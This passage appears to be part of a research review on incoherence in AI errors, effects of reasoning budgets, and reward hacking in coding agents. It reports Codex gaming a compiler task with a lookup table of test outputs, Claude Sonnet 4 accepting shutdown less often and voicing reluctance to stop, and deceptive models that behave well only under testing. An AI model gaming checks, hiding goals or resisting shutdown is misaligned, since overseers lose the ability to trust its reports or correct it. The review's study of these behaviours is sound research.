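The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The pattern on GPQA was similar. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

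In the synthetic task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But every training example came from a procedure aimed at the right point. The experiment therefore gave the models no opportunity to learn a different objective, so it can't show how often they would learn one.

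The original summary emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. A critic objected that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the language-model experiments. Even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence on MMLU fell in four of the five groups. A member of the research team replied that two of the three types of evidence, the survey and the synthetic task, showed a clear rise in incoherence. These two least resemble a test of a reasoning model. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and call the relationship with task length their most robust finding.

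They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state of the text leads to the next according to fixed rules, possibly with some randomness. Almost no possible systems of this kind consistently pursue one goal, so developers would have to work hard to produce one that does. A critic replied that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. The team member agreed and said this was the point, since every useful property takes work. The argument therefore shows that coherence takes work, but not whether training will produce it before or after the right goal.

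### Averaging several attempts

Averaging is the most direct way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 attempts at every GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an average of E attempts has

variance = (variance of one attempt) / E

and the same bias as a single attempt. The Brier scores matched this prediction. With the Kullback–Leibler version, bias also fell slightly, because the researchers had to replace probabilities of zero with tiny positive numbers before taking logarithms.

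Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 40% of its attempts. Using the simple version of the measure, averaging has this effect:

| Attempts in the average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2% |

The model's goal has not changed, but its errors now look almost entirely systematic. Low error-incoherence is therefore no proof of a wrong goal.

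The average in this table is a 40% probability, which a user can treat as a sign of doubt. If the user needs a single answer, a majority vote becomes less accurate as attempts are added, because each attempt is right less than half the time. Averaging does not change the bias, but choosing the most common answer increases it wherever that answer is wrong.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, examined such failures with 20 attempts per question. When the vote was wrong, the wrong attempts tended to give the same answer, especially in larger models and models designed for reasoning. This matters because a vote fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three other options, each gets 20% and the vote will succeed. If four fifths of its errors go to one option, that option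 gets 48%, and adding votes makes it more likely to win.

Some of this agreement follows from how Shen and Yao selected the questions, since a vote can fail only if many attempts give the same wrong answer. But this selection can't easily explain the differences between models. The finding is also compatible with high error-incoherence, because Shen and Yao looked only at failed votes, while Hägele and colleagues also counted occasional errors on questions that a model usually gets right.

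When a model's intermediate and final answers disagreed, Shen and Yao queried three other models. This raised average accuracy by 3.05 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 2.45 points for one with 8 billion. Some of the gain may reflect the ability of the other models, one of which had 70 billion parameters.

Averaging is also hard to use when a model takes actions. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't return the world to its earlier state and try again.

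### A ratio that rises with accuracy

Another objection is that a ratio does not measure danger. The online critique illustrated this with a highly capable model whose tiny errors are nearly all variance. The team member replied that this would be better than the reverse, because the model's bad behaviour would be less likely to add up across copies or over time. That is reasonable for harms that require sustained effort, such as a long secret plan, but less reassuring when a single action, such as deleting a hospital's records, does the damage.

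In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a more technical problem by running the study's code on invented answers. The table shows their results for nine attempts at a three-option question whose correct answer is A. The last column shows the result of applying the Brier version to the same answers.

| Attempts answering A, B and C | Error-incoherence, main version | Error-incoherence, Brier version |
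|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as completely incoherent because of how the main version of the measure finds the central answer. When a model replies with a single letter, averaging the logarithms gives nearly all the probability to the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias is almost zero and any error counts as variance, however rare it is. The Brier version is less extreme but still gives this model a high incoherence score.

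The problem also affects totals over many questions. Suppose a small model always fails four of ten tests and passes each of the other six 90% of the time. A larger model always passes the first four and passes each of the other six 95% of the time. The larger model is at least as consistent on every test, but in the simple version of the measure, its error-incoherence is 95% and the small model's is 12%. The small model's figure is lower because the four tests it always fails add a lot of error and no variance.

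Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. They found the same on GPQA. Larger models are therefore more consistent, even where inconsistency makes up a larger share of their remaining errors.

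This criticism is strongest against the results for model size. Even there, accuracy is not the only influence, because larger models were more accurate on easy questions but had lower error-incoherence. The results for trace length are harder to explain by accuracy, because questions with longer traces had lower accuracy and higher error-incoherence.

A model's answers can also vary without any failure of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4 switching between two answers in almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, though they chose this example because it was among the most variable. The model might be confused, but it might also have no preference or read the question in two ways. Graham and colleagues mention a similar case in which GPT-4o had to choose which of two nationalities' lives to save. When researchers added a neutral option, the model chose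 it every time.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference seemed to justify inconsistent answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, answered each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. Each model took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. This doesn't contradict the finding about long traces, because they switched reasoning off or set it to low wherever the model allowed that.

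### Where a consistent error comes from

Hägele and colleagues write their division of consistent error into two sources as

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term is how far the model departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from the intended one. The first term's name comes from "mesa-optimiser", a word for a trained model that itself pursues a goal.

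Suppose a model should estimate a delivery time of 10 days, but because of a mistake in the training data it is rewarded for answering 12. Early in training, its estimates average 11 days with a variance of 4. That average is 1 day below the rewarded answer, which is itself 2 days too high, so the bias is −1 + 2 = 1. The total error is 1² + 4 = 5, and error-incoherence is 4/5 = 80%. After more training, the estimates average 12 days with a variance of 0.1. The bias is now 0 + 2 = 2, the total error is 2² + 0.1 = 4.1, and error-incoherence is about 2%. The model has improved on its training objective, but its consistent error has grown from 1 day to 2.

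Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification of this kind. Where it does exist, they expect it to become the main source of error as models improve and the other sources shrink, so they recommend more work on reward hacking. If capable models seldom develop and pursue a wrong goal of their own, the consistent errors that remain will mostly be ones that developers trained into them.

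The study therefore does not measure how models behave when the objective is wrong. The error measure would also miss cases such as a SWE-bench program that passes the tests by exploiting a weakness in them and leaves the bug in place. The target on SWE-bench is to pass the tests, so this program counts as having no error.

Kinne (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*. Kinne worries about models whose answers stay consistent while gradually departing from reality, and argues that regulators should not rely on a measure that compares answers with benchmark labels. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. This drift is bias in the study's terms, and the measure would detect it wherever someone knew the right answer, but in ordinary use nobody may know it. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined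 targets and that this limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

Critics also said that the study rules out by assumption deceptive systems, which would behave well during tests and pursue another goal later. The team member disagreed, arguing that a deceptive system consistently brings about an outcome its designers don't want, so its failures would count as bias. This is right about failures that occur during the measurement. But if the system behaves well in all 30 attempts, its hidden goal adds no error, and the ratio reflects only its ordinary mistakes. The system could therefore score as highly incoherent until it acted on that goal.

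Purposeful behaviour can also vary. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would look incoherent. Still, one commenter argued that high variance is some evidence against a capable system with a fixed wrong goal, because such a system would usually know the best action and have no reason to choose at random. The CoinRun agents that kept running to the right showed the consistency one would expect from such a system.

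Another critic complained that error-incoherence combines several mechanisms that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier, or it may act without looking for information that would reveal a danger. It may also understand the situation but choose badly because its training covered such cases poorly. The critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for information. The failures that remained after both changes would be the most likely to come from a problem with the agent's values. The critic expected few to remain, but reported no results.

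A wrong objective can't be identified from consistency alone. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, to study misalignment. Most of these models contradicted themselves far more than the original. Asked 20 times to describe itself, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Asked about unintended goals, it sometimes said that it wanted power and sometimes that it broke rules to make the world better. The training had caused the bad behaviour, but much of it varied between attempts.

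## Experiments that change how long models reason

An experimenter can give a model the same question, vary how long it reasons and measure how its errors change. If an error comes from stopping early, it should shrink as the model reasons for longer. In such experiments, some errors have nearly disappeared, some have hardly changed and some have grown.

### Why the experimenter should set the length

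Many studies instead let the model determine how long it reasons, then compare its long and short traces. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), for example, reports that DeepSeek-R1's errors on questions about other people's beliefs occurred mostly in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Long reasoning may have caused the errors, or hard questions may have caused both the long reasoning and the errors.

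Agarwal and colleagues reduced this issue by separating easy from hard problems and using only those that had both short and long traces. DeepSeek-R1's short traces were more accurate than its long ones on both easy problems (95% against 72%) and hard ones (61% against 48%). Qwen3-32B's short traces were also more accurate on easy problems, but its long traces were more accurate on hard ones (45% against 22%).

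Even on a single problem, a trace may be long because the model has already made an error. Suppose that a model finishes in 1,000 tokens in 80% of its attempts and is right in 95% of those. In the other 20%, it makes an error, reaches a contradiction and writes another 3,000 tokens, which lead to the right answer half the time. Long traces are right 50% of the time and short ones 95%. Yet stopping every trace at 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 86% to 76%, because the model would no longer have the extra tokens it uses to correct its errors.

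Setting the reasoning budget avoids this problem. Researchers run every question at every budget, and early mistakes are equally likely at each, so a difference in accuracy must come from the budget. The two methods can disagree, as they did in Hägele and colleagues' results on science questions.

Raising a model's effort setting may change more than the length of its reasoning trace. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its effort setting rose from the lowest level to high, with no further gain at extra-high. But the model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so it had more information as well as more time.

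### Requested and realised reasoning

A model may also fail to follow the requested reasoning length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length therefore made the reasoning only 1.7 times as long. Accuracy on primary-school mathematics stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that more reasoning would not help, because the amount of reasoning changed so little. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000.

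Effort settings have a similar problem. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data tasks, notes that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat a request for medium effort as a request for high. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that going from medium to high makes no difference.

A hard cap controls the maximum length of a model's reasoning, but it can cut the model off in the middle of an argument. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that six models became much less accurate under tight caps, and that models with concise traces generally lost less accuracy. Hard caps show how long a model needs to reason to finish, but not whether reasoning beyond that point would help.

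### Errors that shrink

The clearest case of a budget-limited error comes from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of logic problems with the same content in different words. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points. At a problem size of 1,024, consistency between the two wordings fell to 78% at low effort but stayed nearly perfect at medium and high. At 2,048, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original problems but only 65% of the reworded ones, although none of its traces reached the length limit. More reasoning let the model handle larger problems, as one would expect if it had the right method and needed more steps.

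Current models also gain on longer practical tasks. These are average scores from *Argo-Bench*, with a dash where a model does not offer a separate level:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
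| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

Qwen may have declined at high effort because it filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, rather than because its reasoning failed. It was the only model that ever filled its window, and longer reasoning fills the window sooner.

Gains can also require much longer outputs. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, describes a preregistered experiment on 66 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The model's results were 2.9 times better at high effort than at the default setting, and 28 times better at extra-high effort. Its median output was 5,100 tokens at high effort and 47,000 at extra-high effort, so an experiment that stopped at 5,000 tokens would have missed most of the improvement.

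On mathematics and code, the UK AI Security Institute has tested much larger budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting everything they read and wrote. The table shows how much the average score rose beyond the budgets that other evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
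|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on software were small partly because the typical budgets are already large. The mathematics result covers only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

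These figures can't show harm from extra computation, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was right. In half the runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without. When they scored only the final submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

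How a model uses the extra computation matters too. Agarwal and colleagues compared several strategies on eight open-weight models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Majority voting generally became more accurate with more attempts. Beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step and extends them, became no more accurate, or less accurate, as it kept more of them. On one mathematics exam, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7% with majority voting over eight attempts and 73.3% with a beam search that kept eight partial answers. As with power sampling, choosing more probable text helps only if probable text tends to be correct.

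### Errors that stay when facts are missing

Zhao and colleagues, whose proof about missing information appeared earlier, ran the largest test of whether longer reasoning helps models recall facts. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of questions without a search tool. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric mostly ask for single facts, while FRAMES often requires combining several, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. To change how long the models reasoned, they varied the effort setting or token budget where a model offered one, and otherwise added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure.

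More reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. Gemini 2.5 was the main exception. Its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points between budgets of 256 and 1,024 tokens, because at the lowest budget it often ran out of tokens before it finished.

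The number of wrong answers changed much more, rising in some models and falling in another. On SimpleQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of questions answered wrong by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. About 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it said it didn't know instead. In both gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, longer reasoning mainly changed how often the model tried to answer.

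Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest how this happens. In one, the model first guessed that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and finally became fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers appeared 17% of the way through the trace at high effort, instead of 46%. But high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answers probably came after more tokens. These figures are consistent with the model settling on a guess after some search and using its remaining tokens to justify it.

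Some reasoning did improve GPT-5's accuracy. On SimpleQA, it rose from 20.1% with almost no reasoning to 41.4% at low effort, which used about 480 tokens, and on FRAMES it rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA didn't improve, going from 3.8% to 3.3%. Apparently, GPT-5 had stored many facts that it could retrieve only with some reasoning, whereas the much smaller Qwen model hadn't stored them.

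Voting, by contrast, made models less willing to answer. With 15 attempts instead of one, all five models tested gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote, while most models' accuracy barely changed. When the researchers stopped telling models to abstain if unsure, Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and more reasoning still brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Developers can therefore reduce these errors by changing the incentive to guess, but models would need new information to give the right answers.

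More reasoning can also change accuracy without closing a performance gap. *MemoReason* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on questions about real facts and on fictitious counterparts, where the model's memory could not help. At low, medium and high effort, accuracy was 90.8%, 94.3% and 92.7% on the real facts and 87.7%, 89.9% and 88.3% on the fictitious ones. The gap was at least 3 points at every level, so extra reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar material.

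### Cognitive biases at different budgets

If cognitive biases in language models come from thinking too little, they should weaken as the budget grows. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every vignette had a neutral version and a version with a feature known to sway people, such as an irrelevant number. The model chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the bias score was

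k × (average choice with the feature − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an irrelevant number moves the average choice from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.16.

The seven models were DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, and GPT-5.1. Kraishan set the reasoning models' limits at 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and asked for ten answers in each condition, which made 12,350 calls in all. The average numbers of reasoning tokens were very different from the limits:

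| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the calls converted GPT-5.1's three nonzero limits into effort levels, and the model reasoned the same amount under all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of zero, so Kraishan excluded those responses and used the ordinary DeepSeek and Qwen models for comparison.

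Reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts. Their average score, ignoring its direction, was 0.031 higher, which could easily be chance (p = .157). No model's bias fell reliably as its realised reasoning increased. Only anchoring ran in the human direction:

| Bias in people | Average score in the models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: staying close to an irrelevant number | +0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
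| Availability: overrating what comes easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Escalation: persisting with a failing project after investing in it | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation: favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing: choosing differently when gains are described as losses | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion: weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |

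After correction for testing six biases at once, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable.

The negative scores are hard to interpret. Kraishan treats any shift between the two versions as an error, because they are supposed to differ only in something irrelevant. But Kraishan also suggests that someone maximising expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. If that is right, the two versions are not equivalent and the shift may not be an error. Since loss aversion had the largest score, this doubt applies to about a third of the average that Kraishan tracked across budgets.

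Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of its original size. The drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057), and anchoring rose in DeepSeek-V3. Longer reasoning had no statistically significant effect either, so the data don't show that the instruction works better, although the paper presents the instruction as a success and longer reasoning as a failure.

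The evidence that reasoning fails to reduce bias is strongest for Claude, because its limit varied its reasoning from none to about 600 tokens. For GPT-5.1, the only comparison is between no reasoning and very little. The limits had so little effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that most of the variation in reasoning length came from the models themselves, so their results have the same problems as comparisons of natural traces. Qwen3's score fell by an estimated 0.066 for each doubling of its reasoning length, over a fifth of its average score, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

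The highest average in the study was about 3,400 tokens, which is small for current models, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. With five vignettes per bias, the study could have detected only a large and consistent effect. The results are evidence against the idea that a few hundred tokens of reasoning eliminate anchoring, but they provide little evidence about the effect of 50,000 tokens.

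An earlier experiment was more favourable to reasoning models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), language models played buyers in price negotiations where the seller opened with an anchor. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, lost significantly less than ordinary models when warned about the tactic, and QwQ did so even without the warning. The experiment compared different models, not different reasoning budgets, so the reasoning models' advantage may have come from their training.

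Anchoring may also depend on confidence. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if wrong, and shifted toward them when unsure, even if accurate. If so, longer reasoning would reduce anchoring only when it made the model surer of its own estimate.

### Errors that grow

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, aimed to build tasks on which models perform worse when they reason for longer. They tested three models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three with open weights, and varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the first, they either specified a reasoning budget and told the model it had to use all of it, or used OpenAI's effort settings. In the second, they set no budget, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length.

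| Task | Requesting more reasoning | Comparing natural lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude models got worse; OpenAI models stayed nearly perfect; Qwen3 and QwQ improved | Claude, o4-mini and the open-weight models did worse in longer traces |
| Counting, with irrelevant program code | Claude models got worse; OpenAI models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did worse; most others changed little |
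| Predicting grades without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse; the others were mixed | Mostly no clear trend |
| Predicting grades with examples | Little change except in o3-mini, which got worse | Little change except in o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved; most others showed no clear trend | All nine did worse in longer traces |

A typical counting question said that you have an apple and an orange, followed this with as many as five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, every model was nearly always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was program code. In its traces, the model often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. Accuracy also declined when Gema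 and colleagues told the Claude models that they need not use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token does not fully explain the decline. Because the models started near 100%, the task could show harm from longer reasoning but hardly any benefit.

OpenAI's models were not distracted by the irrelevant mathematics but had trouble with questions that resembled familiar puzzles. In another version, the question resembled the birthday paradox, which concerns how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday, but it asked only how many rooms there were. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting text. The researchers think the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle, so the model no longer tried to apply the complicated solution.

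In the grades task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Eight or sixteen examples of real students supplied the missing information and largely corrected the error. This is strong evidence that the error came from a false assumption about what affects grades.

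On the logic puzzles, the same models became less accurate with longer reasoning when the researchers compared natural traces, but improved or stayed the same when the researchers set the budget. Gema and colleagues suggest that models allocate reasoning badly when no budget is set. However, in the longest traces the models were often trying to resolve contradictions, so an earlier mistake could have caused both the length and the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's steepest fall on the counting task, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, also appeared only in natural traces.

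Longer reasoning did no significant harm on many other tasks. Adding irrelevant remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy to the counting questions hardly affected performance. Performance did not decline on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with easy distractors, although the traces there were under 1,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made no difference or helped on most of the nine tasks where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to expose failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does.

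More reasoning effort still occasionally lowers the accuracy of newer models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at extra-high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lost accuracy at one step up in effort. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on word meanings and found that more effort raised GPT-5 Nano's accuracy from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Its subtitle suggests that the main limit on scores is now mistakes in the answer key, which more reasoning can't fix.

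A task that a model solves at low effort but fails at high effort is weaker evidence of harm. Sun and colleagues found many such reversals among agents, even where the overall score improved. But if a model tries each task once at each level, and its chance of solving each one rises from 70% to 80%, chance alone will still produce reversals on 14% of tasks (0.7 × 0.2). Sun and colleagues therefore avoid claiming that the chance of success fell on any particular task.

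*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models often reach the correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one. Stopping at the right moment would raise accuracy, but only someone who already knew the answer could identify that moment reliably. A model that considers both answers to a yes-or-no question will always have considered the correct one at some point, even if it can't tell which is correct.

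### Questions about shutdown and power

Gema and colleagues also gave the nine models 15 sets of questions on topics such as seeking power, cooperating with other AIs and accepting changes to their goals. Most results were flat or noisy. The clearest decline was in the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown, which fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1.

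Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to say it had no sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it described a reluctance to stop helping people, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated. The extra reasoning may have revealed a preference that training had produced, or led the model to write a more elaborate answer to a question about feelings. Gema and colleagues measured only what the models said, not whether they would resist being switched off. They discussed this set because its trends were the clearest of the 15, so it does not represent the rest.

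### Matching the patterns to their sources

| Effect of more reasoning | Examples | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| The error shrinks | GPT-5.4's logic problems; Claude Opus 5.5's data tasks; GPT-5's first few hundred tokens of recall | Too little computation |
| The error stays | Obscure facts; the gap between real and fictitious questions; anchoring in Claude Haiku 4.5, over a narrow range | Missing knowledge or a learned habit |
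| The error grows | Claude's distraction by irrelevant details; grade predictions without examples | False assumptions that longer reasoning develops further |
| Wrong answers grow while accuracy stays level | Factual questions that gpt-oss-20b had declined at low effort | Missing knowledge combined with an incentive to guess |

The errors that grow with longer reasoning can all occur without the model having a wrong goal. A model that has learned from difficult training problems that every detail matters will look for a use for irrelevant details, and a larger reasoning budget gives it more time to find one. Changing how answers are scored would help test for a wrong goal, but these experiments mostly changed only the budget. Zhao and colleagues came closest by changing the instruction about abstaining, which greatly altered how often models guessed.

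## What agents do when the tests are imperfect

Developers increasingly use reasoning models as coding agents, which write a program, run it and revise it over many steps. An agent can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so developers often judge the code by automated tests. The proxy score is therefore the share of tests passed, and the agent can run the tests itself and use the results to improve its score.

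### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test results overstate a program's quality. The researchers gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging in size from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own reference program) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task came with a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The agents never saw a second set, the held-out tests, which combine those features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query.

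The measure of reward hacking is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The specification requires every combination that the held-out tests check, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues therefore argue that a genuine solution should have no gap, and they treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with many models. An outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version of the code and chose which version to develop further. Nearly all the agents came close to passing every visible test, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under all three search strategies. This gap was smaller for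 models with higher scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, but even the strongest models had one.

The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points (the paper's summary gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

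The longer tasks also had fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one test for every 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 visible tests for 45,600 lines, or one for every 840. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of tests. If so, writing more tests for long programs might reduce the gap, but the main experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of test coverage.

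### Whether more search closes the gap

The gap did not reliably shrink as the search continued, as it should if agents only needed more time to turn a rough program into a coherent one. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The most severe gaps often grew too. No search strategy was best for every agent. Tree search, which can return to earlier versions and develop them in a new direction, gave Codex its highest held-out score but OpenCode its largest gap.

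The gap between visible and held-out test scores can grow while a program improves, so the held-out score is a better guide to whether further search does harm. Suppose that a program passes 40% of visible tests and 35% of held-out tests after ten steps, and 95% and 60% after fifty. The gap has grown from 5 points to 35, but the program is much better. Early versions can also have a small gap because they don't work, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

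In one run, Codex had to write a compiler for the C programming language. The search first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version contained no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, so the new version only had to recognise each test and look up its output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program selected it because it had the higher visible score. Choosing by score can make even a rare cheat the winner, as in best-of-N sampling with a flawed reward model.

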